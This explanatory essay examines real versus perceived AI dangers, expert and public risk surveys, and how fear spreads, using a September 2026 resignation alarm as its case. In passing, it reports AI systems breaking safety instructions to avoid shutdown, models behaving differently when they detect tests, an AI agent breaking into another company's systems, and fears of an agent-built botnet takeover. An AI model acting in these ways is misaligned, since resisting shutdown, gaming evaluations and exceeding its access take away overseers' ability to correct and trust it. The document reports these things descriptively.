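# Telling Real AI Dangers from Public Fears, and How Fear Shapes Policy

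## Risk, perceived risk and two kinds of mistake

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from data to produce text, images, predictions or actions. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Fears about AI range from wrong medical advice and faked pornography to mass unemployment, engineered diseases and the loss of human control over machines. Members of the public, experts and governments all disagree among themselves about which of these fears deserve attention. This disagreement matters because governments write laws in response to what people fear as well as what researchers have measured, and both overestimating and underestimating a danger can do damage.

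Much of the argument depends on words that people use loosely, especially "risk" and "real". One example is enough to define them. Someone describes a symptom to a chatbot, and the chatbot confidently gives wrong medical advice.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is something that could cause harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. A chatbot that sometimes gets drug doses wrong is a hazard even if nobody uses it. Exposure is people's contact with the hazard, which in this case depends on who asks the chatbot about doses and how often. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*, from the United Nations' disaster-reduction office (UNISDR), describes risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The glossary in PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines vulnerability as the characteristics that make people more susceptible to a hazard. For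 example, a frightened parent may be more vulnerable to a wrong dose than a pharmacist, who would probably catch the error.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. An assessed risk is an estimate of both, based on evidence and made by a stated method so that others can check it.

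A rough estimate of this kind starts with the number of health conversations. The United Nations panel cites a report that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness. If each of a billion weekly users had one conversation a week, that would make 250 million health conversations a week. If one in ten million of them led to a death, a figure chosen purely for illustration, there would be 25 deaths a week, or 1,300 a year. If the true figure were one in a hundred thousand, there would be 130,000 a year. The number of conversations is easier to estimate than the probability, which is a guess, and a hundredfold error in the probability makes the total wrong by the same factor. The total also doesn't subtract the people whom good advice from a chatbot saved, or those who would have found equally bad advice on a web page.

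An average also doesn't show how deaths are spread over time. Those 1,300 deaths a year could occur steadily, or they could reflect a one-in-twenty chance each year that a faulty update kills 26,000 people. The expected number is the same, but a health ministry would prepare for the two quite differently.

Perceived risk is how dangerous people feel or say something is. Researchers study it by asking people to judge hazardous activities and technologies. *Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reviews this work. Someone who has just read about a poisoning may fear health chatbots intensely, while a neighbour who has had fifty good answers does not fear them at all, and dread or familiarity can account for much of the difference. Both the assessed figure and the feeling are human judgements about a quantity that nobody observes directly, and people who assess risks also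 choose what to count, so it would be a mistake to treat the figure as the truth and the feeling as the error.

### Four things "real" can mean

When people call an AI danger real, or deny that it is, they may mean any of four things.

They may mean that the harm is already documented. The United Nations panel lists sexual deepfakes (faked images or video of real people), which now circulate more often online. It also lists severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal, linked to chatbots that reinforce a user's existing beliefs. In the medical example, a hospital has a record of a patient who took the wrong dose because a chatbot recommended it. Even then, the cause can be disputed, since "linked to" is a weaker claim than "caused by".

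They may mean that tests have shown the harm to be possible. Researchers have produced the dangerous behaviour under controlled conditions, but nobody is known to have been hurt. The panel reports, for instance, that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Such a test shows that a system can do something, but not how often it would do so among ordinary users. A clean result is also less reliable than it looks, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

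A danger may also have a plausible mechanism that nobody has demonstrated from end to end. For example, thousands of clinics could come to rely on one model, its developer could ship an update with a subtle error about a common drug, and staff who have lost the habit of checking could pass the error on to patients in the same week. The individual steps have some support. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that relying on AI encourages people to trust its output without enough scrutiny, but the whole chain has not been demonstrated. The same is true of much of the concern about loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them, although some of the steps have appeared in tests.

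Finally, some fears have no stated mechanism, such as "chatbots will destroy medicine". Nobody can estimate the risk or test the claim until someone explains how it would happen. The person who voices the fear may still have noticed a real problem, so asking for the mechanism is more useful than laughing.

A danger can move from one of these groups to another as evidence comes in. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers now actively use general-purpose AI in their operations, so the evidence for AI-assisted hacking no longer comes only from laboratory results.

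People usually call a danger "speculative" when it depends on an undemonstrated mechanism. The word describes the state of the evidence, but it is easily taken to mean "false". In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, James Lewis calls the idea of AI as an existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact", partly because earlier panics about famine and overpopulation proved wrong. Those failures are a reason for some caution about predictions of disaster, but they don't show whether a particular AI mechanism would work. The title of ITIF's *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism* (2023), from another think tank, makes a narrower claim, which could be true even if the danger were real.

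A clean record can prove little about safety, as the space shuttle Challenger shows. It flew nine successful missions before it was lost in 1986, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists that record among the reasons safety warnings went unheeded. Yet a vehicle with a one-in-twenty chance of disaster on every flight would survive nine flights about 63% of the time (0.95⁹). Toxicologists face the same problem. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer requires strong evidence before classing a substance as probably not carcinogenic, and that only one substance had met the standard when they wrote.

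None of this makes a speculative danger likely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote as opponents, object that nobody has past data to calibrate a probability of disaster from human-level AI. That is a good reason to distrust a precise percentage, but it doesn't settle whether the danger exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers use evidence beyond a count of victims, including historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

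### False alarms and missed dangers

People who must decide before the evidence is complete can make two kinds of mistake. They can act on a danger that turns out to be absent or minor (a false alarm), or they can dismiss or neglect one that turns out to be serious (a missed danger).

| | The danger was serious | The danger was absent or minor |
|---|---|---|
| **People acted** | Justified precaution: a developer withdraws a chatbot that would have poisoned patients | False alarm: a ministry bans health chatbots whose advice was sound |
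| **People did not act** | Missed danger: officials wave complaints away, and wrong doses kill patients | Justified restraint: officials leave the chatbots alone, and no harm follows |

Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting more readily on the same evidence leads to fewer missed dangers but more false alarms, while better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake.

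The United States had a false alarm in 1976, when it prepared for a swine flu epidemic that never came. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918–1919 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. Leading flu and public health experts voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and President Ford obtained $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. As Hansen and Tickner recount, about 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. The syndrome had affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

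*The Precautionary Principle and Emerging Biological Risks* (Stoto, 2002) compares that episode with a missed danger from the early 1980s, the spread of HIV through donated blood. US health officials reported the first AIDS cases among people with haemophilia in 1982. Blood banks resisted the stricter screening available at the time, arguing that the evidence for transmission through blood was thin. By the time a test for the virus came into use in 1985, transfusions and clotting products had infected thousands of people. Stoto sees the same weakness in both episodes: policymakers tended to act fully or not at all, when they could have taken intermediate steps and adjusted them as information arrived. In 1976 one adviser did suggest making the vaccine and stockpiling it until there was a clearer signal of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

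The table sorts cases by how they ended, which is a poor guide to whether the decisions were good. Hansen and Tickner think it is far from obvious that Ford chose wrongly, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. Also, if a developer corrects a dosing fault and no patient dies, a sceptic can always say that there was never any danger. Hansen and Tickner therefore do not count a regulation as a false alarm merely because the harm failed to appear. They also require later scientific evidence, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more on the scale they use), that the activity did not pose the suspected risk.

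### When the public is right and experts are wrong

Experts sometimes raise false alarms, as they did with swine flu, and the public sometimes has good reason to doubt official estimates of risk. In 1975 the Rasmussen report, a study of safety at US commercial reactors, estimated the odds of an accident like the one that happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its range ran from 1 in 250 to 1 in 25,000 reactor-years, but Hansen and Tickner point out that it left out human error, among other factors. Someone with no training who distrusted the official odds because operators make mistakes would have identified a real gap in the calculation.

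Sometimes the two sides are answering different questions. A count of deaths leaves out consent, fairness and control. A clinic that passes its patients' questions to a chatbot without telling them has wronged them even if every answer is correct. Unsafe answers disproportionately affect people who speak less-resourced languages. Patients can stop using a chatbot they chose, but not one their insurer imposes. Deepfake pornography would account for few deaths, but the United Nations panel reports that the vast majority of its targets are women and that it can discourage them from taking part in public life. A person who ranks it above some deadlier hazard may have all the facts right.

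People with good values can still be wrong about the facts. Many British parents refused the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine for their children after a small study in 1998 suggested a link with autism. Several large studies then found no such link, so the parents were wrong on that question, as the health agencies had said.

Experts can also have a stake in the technology they assess. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen signatories to a prominent 2024 article calling for strong evidence before far-reaching AI regulation had commercial ties to the industry that the article did not disclose. According to the United Nations panel, the companies being evaluated largely design the safety evaluation methods, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Interests can also lead people to exaggerate danger. In the CSIS commentary, Lewis accuses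 companies and commentators of using talk of apocalypse to win attention. A stake is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it does not show that the claim is false. Professional habits can matter even when experts have no financial stake. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that an exposure causes harm. That standard helps keep false discoveries out of scientific journals, but regulators who apply it are more likely to miss real dangers.

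### Questions to ask of any feared harm

Five questions turn a fear, or a reassurance, into something that people can check.

1. What is the causal path? For the chatbot, the patient asks, the model errs, the patient believes it, no doctor or pharmacist notices, and the drug does its damage. A missing step means that the fear needs more work before anyone can estimate it.
2. What would happen without AI? The patient might have searched the web, asked a relative or done nothing. Only the difference, the marginal risk, is harm that the chatbot adds.
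3. How often does it occur? Ten poisonings among a thousand conversations and ten among 250 million are very different findings. People also poison themselves by accident without any chatbot, and that base rate has to come off the count.
4. How bad can it get? The worst plausible case matters as well as the average one, along with whether the harm is reversible and whether it could strike many people at once.
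5. What observation would change the estimate? If poison centres saw no more dosing accidents among chatbot users than among similar people who do not use them, the estimate should fall. A cluster of cases after a software update should raise it.

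## How the public and experts judge the dangers of AI

People judge most dangers long before anyone has established how they cause harm or counted the victims. Psychologists began studying these judgments in the 1970s, using examples such as nuclear power, pesticides and X-rays, and researchers have since applied the same methods to AI. Several surveys from 2024 also asked similar questions of the public and people who work on AI. The two groups share many worries. One of their widest disagreements is over jobs, and it is more about how bad the effects would be than about what will happen.

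### Dread and the unknown

*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) helped found the psychometric approach, which measures perceived risk with rating scales. *Rating the Risks*, by the same group, describes such a study. Four groups of people ranked 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, swimming, food colouring and nuclear power, by riskiness. The groups were students, members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), members of the Active Club, and experts. Participants then gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others relative to it, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky.

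The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' average scores followed those estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Laypeople's scores followed the estimates only moderately. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it much lower and ranked surgery, swimming and X-rays higher than laypeople did.

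Expectations about the worst case explained part of the difference. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The Rasmussen report had estimated that the maximum credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, which excludes deaths from cancer years later. But few of the other 29 items could cause a disaster on that scale, so worst-case expectations could not explain the rest of the pattern.

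The researchers therefore asked everyone to rate each hazard on nine further characteristics, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how familiar it is, whether it could kill many people at once and how much dread it arouses. Many of the ratings rose and fell together. For example, a hazard that people rated as voluntary was usually also rated as well known and controllable. A single combined score can replace such related scales with little loss of information. Factor analysis, a statistical procedure that finds these combinations, reduced the nine scales to two factors, which looked the same in every group.

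In his 1987 review, Slovic calls the two factors "dread" and "unknown". Hazards high on dread seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Those high on the unknown factor seem new, unobservable and slow to show their effects. People rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of every scale. X-rays also involve radiation, but people saw them as more familiar and more voluntary, and dreaded them much less.

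Dread is the factor that matters most for policy. In Slovic's review, the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risk reduced and strictly regulated. Death counts are a much poorer guide to lay opinion. *Rating the Risks* found that the risk scores of the students and League members could be predicted almost perfectly from ratings of dread and lethality, plus people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' scores.

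The near-perfect fit between dread and risk ratings holds for group averages across 30 hazards, and averages hide disagreement. The Active Club members, for example, ranked nuclear power only eighth. The same people supplied both sets of ratings, so a general dislike of a technology could have raised both.

AI might score high on both factors because it is new, its workings are hard to see, and it is often imposed by an employer or an insurer. Attitudes to AI also seem to be part of a wider outlook. According to *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which sorts American adults into groups by their views of AI, people who find one class of technology threatening tend to find others threatening too.

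### Judging by memory and by feeling

Few people know the statistics when they judge a risk, so they rely on mental shortcuts. One is the availability heuristic, in which people judge an event to be likely if examples come easily to mind. This often works, because common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study of how well people judge the frequency of different causes of death. Students and members of the League of Women Voters were told that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They got the broad order right but overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which killed about 15 times as many, and they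 wrongly believed that homicide killed more people than diabetes. The causes they overestimated were dramatic ones. Coverage in two newspapers on opposite coasts had much the same bias, although the researchers noted that coverage may reflect readers' interests as well as shape them.

Availability can also make people complacent. The same paper quotes a study of people living on flood plains, who tended not to worry about floods larger than the largest they had recently experienced. Anyone who relies on memory in this way will underrate a disaster that has never happened, which is a serious weakness when judging a new technology.

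People are most familiar with the AI failures they can see on the screen. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 people in the United States short scenarios based on reported incidents, such as a request for nut-free recipes that goes wrong. Participants were widely aware of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, in how developers collect data or decide to release a product. These results are consistent with the availability heuristic, though the study did not test it.

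A second shortcut is the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their overall feeling about it. They judge a technology useful and safe if they like it, and useless and dangerous if they don't. But something can be both very useful and very dangerous, like a powerful drug or a fast car. A strong negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit is therefore a sign that feeling may be partly shaping these judgments.

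### Seventy-one possible futures

In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany looked for such patterns in opinions about AI. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from "promotes innovation" to "destroys humanity". The journal *AI & Society* published the peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, in April 2026.

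The public sample was 1,100 people in Germany, chosen to match the population in age, gender, social status and region. The expert sample was 119 people, mostly academics in Germany. Each participant rated 15 randomly drawn statements on six-point scales for how likely the development described was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they found it overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, so a likelihood score of +50 does not mean a 50% probability.

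On average, the experts rated the developments as more likely than the public did (25 versus 13), less risky (19 versus 35) and more useful (15 versus −5). The experts' overall judgment was slightly negative (−4), while the public's was clearly negative (−20). The results varied considerably across the 71 statements.

| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood: experts / public | Risk: experts / public | Overall verdict: experts / public |
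|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 | −92 / −66 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 / 13 | 62 / 38 | −59 / −33 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47 / 30 | 13 / 46 | 39 / −15 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −51 / −46 |
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 3 / −34 |
| creates many jobs | 16 / −31 | −21 / 29 | 44 / −5 |

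The experts were more worried than the public about crime and discrimination, and far less worried about medical decisions. The groups' likelihood ratings for loss of control fell on opposite sides of the midpoint, but their overall judgments of it were almost equally negative. Only about 25 of the 119 experts rated each statement, so each expert figure in the table is a rough estimate.

Brauner and colleagues then used regression to find out how a person's ratings of risk and benefit relate to that person's overall verdict. A regression finds the weights that best predict one quantity from others. With all ratings written as fractions between −1 and 1, the results were:

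- Experts: verdict = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: verdict = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

If two members of the public find AI equally useful but one rates its risk 20 points higher, that person's overall judgment of AI will on average be about 7 points lower (20 × 0.361). Between two experts, the same difference in perceived risk goes with a drop of only about 4 points. Perceived benefit carries more weight than perceived risk in both groups, about twice as much for the public and three times as much for the experts. The experts' ratio is imprecise because their sample is small and the margin of error on their risk weight runs from roughly 0.09 to 0.30.

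Experts judge AI more favorably than the public does because the two groups see different amounts of risk and benefit in the same developments. Differences in how they weigh risk and benefit explain almost none of the gap between their average verdicts. Putting the experts' average ratings of risk and benefit into the public's equation gives a predicted verdict of about zero, slightly more favorable than the experts' own. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' equation gives about −20, the same as the public's actual verdict.

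The weights do not prove that people first assess risk and benefit and then add them up. Someone who dislikes AI may rate it as risky and useless because of that dislike, as the affect heuristic suggests. Perceived risk and benefit correlated at −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts, which fits the idea that general feeling influences the public's answers more than the experts'. Brauner and colleagues offer a related explanation, that people prefer their opinions about a technology to be consistent.

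### Where the public and experts agree

The largest American comparison of public and expert views is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts surveyed in the summer and autumn of 2024. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index still drew on these figures, according to *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026).

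The public is much more concerned about AI in general than experts are. About half of the public (51%) felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of experts. The two groups are often close on particular harms. Pew found that 66% of the public and 70% of experts were "extremely" or "very" concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group said the same about bias. In both groups, more people feared that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

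O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London found a similar pattern when they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers worldwide in June and July 2024 (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They took several questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Only 9% of the researchers thought that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. But when the researchers chose from a list of possible harms, their top three were the same as the public's: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. In fourth place, the public put worse customer service and the researchers put reduced social interaction. The comparison is approximate because one survey was global and the other national.

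Imagining the Digital Future's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* reports that privacy was the top worry of both American adults and technology experts, although the experts' views came from a non-scientific canvass.

An expert can expect great benefits from AI and still consider it dangerous. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a study by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), who grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by their views of AI's risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. A further 21% of the scientists were simply positive. The experts a headline calls "optimistic" may therefore include many who would agree with the public about the dangers.

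### The fear of losing jobs

Job loss is the clearest exception to this agreement. In Pew's survey, 56% of the public were highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs, compared with 25% of the experts. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the experts doubted that jobs would disappear or expected losses but worried about them less.

The Aachen study asked about likelihood and value separately. The experts thought it somewhat more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, and the two groups rated the risk to themselves about the same. Yet the experts judged the prospect of widespread job losses neutral overall, while the public judged it strongly negative. The experts also leaned towards expecting AI to create many jobs, and the public leaned firmly against it. It seems that the experts pictured new jobs replacing old ones and the public pictured jobs disappearing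 without replacement. Most of the experts were German academics, so their views may not match those of Pew's American sample, but the result shows that low concern doesn't necessarily mean expecting nothing to happen.

People also expect AI to affect workers in general more than themselves. Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* cites a Pew survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on workers, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. They may be right if AI cannot easily take over their work. They may also share the common belief that misfortune happens to other people. Slovic and colleagues found the same optimism among motorists, most of whom think they drive better than average.

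Evidence from the labour market so far is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes early evidence of no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in a few exposed occupations, such as writing. The overall figure fits the experts' calm, though the falling demand fits the public's worry, at least for people trying to get a first job. Total employment can hold steady while particular groups lose work, and students who trained for jobs that no longer exist may not be suited to the vacancies that remain.

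Neither finding settles what will happen later. Employers may need years to reorganise work around a new tool, and both groups gave their answers in 2024, when the tools could do much less. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones.

Measuring AI's effect on jobs is also harder than counting redundancies. Firms cut and create jobs all the time, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Others may stop hiring juniors, which produces no redundancies. A fair test compares employment in occupations where AI can do much of the work with employment in similar occupations where it can't, before and after firms adopt it. If employment in the exposed occupations kept pace for several years, including for new entrants, the public's fear would look exaggerated. If it fell steadily behind and the displaced workers found only worse-paid jobs, the experts'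 neutral verdict would be hard to defend.

### How far experts can serve as the yardstick

The gap between public and expert opinion measures public error only if the experts know the answer, the sample represents them and the question captures what they think. Each of these conditions is doubtful in at least some of the surveys.

An AI researcher has an advantage in judging what a model can do. But the model's effect on wages depends on employers, unions and customers, and the researcher may know no more about them than anyone else. Expertise also doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which experts predicted events only slightly better than laypeople. Slovic and colleagues report that seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing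 the true figure, and none of the ranges contained it.

Samples of experts are also less expert and less representative than the word suggests. In the Aachen study, 62 of the 119 described themselves as having basic knowledge or being "well-informed", and 57 as experts or recognised authorities. The researchers found many of them through their own professional networks. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had published papers in AI and related fields. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and about 5.3% of those invited finished it.

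A low response rate matters most if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Just over 3% of the London team's respondents named existential risk, such as human extinction, as their greatest worry about AI. If researchers with that worry had been half as likely to answer as their colleagues, the true share would be nearly 7%. If they had been twice as likely, it would be under 2%. Existential risk would be a minority's main worry in either case, so even a fairly large response bias would not change the basic finding.

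Selection can also make experts as a whole seem more worried than they are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of specialists in AI risk, warns that people who volunteer for such a study may be more concerned than experts in general. Honest surveys of people who build AI and people who study its dangers can give very different impressions of what experts think.

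Experts' hopes and interests may also influence how they judge AI. In Pew's survey, 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, against 24% of the public. Many of the experts are probably right about themselves, since demand for their skills is high, but a call-centre worker can infer little from that about her own prospects. Experts' views also seem to depend on where they work. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. O'Donovan and colleagues likewise found that researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much. Academics may know less about what companies do, so the difference does not prove bias. Researchers in firms did not dismiss every danger, and 9% of them named jobs as their main worry, slightly more than the 7% elsewhere.

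The wording of a question can change the answer as much as the choice of respondents can. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which one group estimated the death rate from influenza directly and gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Another group was told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their answers implied 6 deaths per 100,000 cases.

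People tend to forget what a list leaves out. In another of the experiments, participants saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with a final category for "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes from the diagram, participants should have raised their estimate for "other" about sixfold, but they only doubled it. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. When a survey offers a list of AI harms, respondents may therefore agree partly because they are all choosing from the same list.

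An open question avoids that problem, but someone then has to sort the answers into categories. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers. Malicious use came first with only 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. The figure for existential risk, 3.4%, depends on where the team drew the line between categories, since another 4.0% of answers fell under "alignment and control", which concerns whether AI systems follow human values and stay under human control. Some answers received more than one label, so the two categories together cover between 4.0% and 7.4% of respondents. Smaller categories, such as "disempowerment" and "safety", contain some related fears.

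The danger a person worries about most may also differ from the one they consider most severe. A researcher could think that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and still name fraud as their greatest worry, because fraud is happening now. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that policymakers should concentrate on present social harms rather than speculate about future ones. Their survey is good evidence that many researchers worry most about present harms. It can't show that future harms are unlikely, because the team deliberately didn't ask researchers for the probability of a catastrophe. In the team's view, such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future.

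Researchers' answers also varied with their expectations about the technology. Among those who considered artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work) inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group was five times as likely as the first to name hype. Both groups work in the field, so a policymaker who wants to defer to experts still has to decide which group to believe.

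Even if experts all agreed, they could not settle every disagreement about the dangers of AI. In a guide to risk controversies for the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, Baruch Fischhoff argues that laypeople and experts are often solving different problems. Researchers can estimate, for example, how many people will lose their jobs and how many will find other work. But whether a larger economy makes up for a lost career is a value judgment, on which an expert in machine learning has no more authority than anyone else.

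## How a fear of AI spreads

Most people have never tested an AI system for dangerous behaviour and do not know anyone who has. They learn about the dangers from journalists, colleagues, campaigners and company leaders, so how large a fear grows depends partly on how it spreads. Two well-known theories describe how fears spread. A public alarm that began with one resignation in September 2026 fits them only in part.

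### Social amplification and availability cascades

Roger Kasperson and colleagues set out the first theory in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). In social amplification, media, groups and institutions raise or lower the perceived size of a risk. It starts with an event that few people witness, such as an accident or a leaked report. Everyone else hears about it from scientists, reporters, officials or friends, who each select some details and add an interpretation. People then act on the version that reaches them. They stop buying the product, demand rules or come to distrust similar technologies, and this can do more damage than the event did.

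A small event can spread fear if it seems to reveal a larger problem. Slovic's 1987 review gives the example of the Three Mile Island accident, which killed nobody at the time but brought stricter regulation and higher costs to the whole nuclear industry. People took it as a sign that the experts did not fully understand or control their reactors.

The second theory comes from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). In an availability cascade, repetition makes a belief seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. Some people join in because they know little about the subject and take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. Others have doubts but keep them quiet, because a doubter may look callous or corrupt. Activists can start a cascade on purpose, and politicians who face a seemingly unanimous public find it hard to wait for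 better evidence.

People can mistake repeated warnings for new evidence. Suppose a chatbot is safe, and each person who tries it has a two-in-three chance of judging it correctly. There is a one-in-nine chance that the first two users both judge it dangerous. If they do, and say so, a third user who has a good experience will still repeat the warning, because two reports against one make danger look more likely. Everyone after her does the same, whatever their own experience, so ten warnings contain no more evidence than the first two.

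Either process can stop early. Editors may ignore the event, or a trusted specialist may supply missing context, such as how often the same thing happens without AI. Cascades are especially fragile because a few people who openly report contrary experience can outweigh many people who were only copying others. An agency that must gather evidence before acting can also delay the action people demand, even while the alarm continues.

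Neither theory implies that the fear is false. Amplification can draw attention to a neglected danger, and more of it in 1982 might have pushed American blood banks to screen donors for HIV sooner. The same processes can also make a danger seem smaller than it is. Radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, has never frightened people much, since it has no smell, causes no dramatic accidents and gives people no one to blame. Reassuring beliefs can also spread by repetition, and people who don't want to look like cranks may keep their worries to themselves.

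### The alarm of September 2026

The alarm followed two events in July. An AI agent from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies also signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI research, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

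On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026), an Associated Press report. Other accounts count views, and one person can account for several. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, put the count at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times that of Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reported 173 million on 25 September, so nearly all of those views came in the first five days.

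Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone "within the next decade" above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that employees with more seniority were more concerned. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that by 12 September three US senators were backing the same AI safety bill.

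That Saturday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that gave two reasons for slowing the rate at which AI models improve. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The Hugging Face attack had also persuaded him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

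His plan had three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Next, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He stressed that this did not mean halting model training.

Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, replied "Dario is right", and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company was considering slower development.

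Sceptics had already begun to respond. On 11 September Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that people who blindly believed predictions of extinction would miss real risks such as economic upheaval. Four days later the AI developer Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, called the resignation part of an orchestrated campaign by the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and often ranks AI among the worst dangers. Goertzel thought Coxon's fear was sincere, and he admitted that some of his evidence about Coxon's past funding was online gossip.

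On 18 September, Sharp (2026) attacked the warnings themselves in *Some of All Fears*. He argued that the Hugging Face attack had done very little damage, that launching a nuclear weapon takes several people, and that banks keep offline backups. President Trump also dismissed fears of an AI takeover as "a HOAX".

### Where the theories fit

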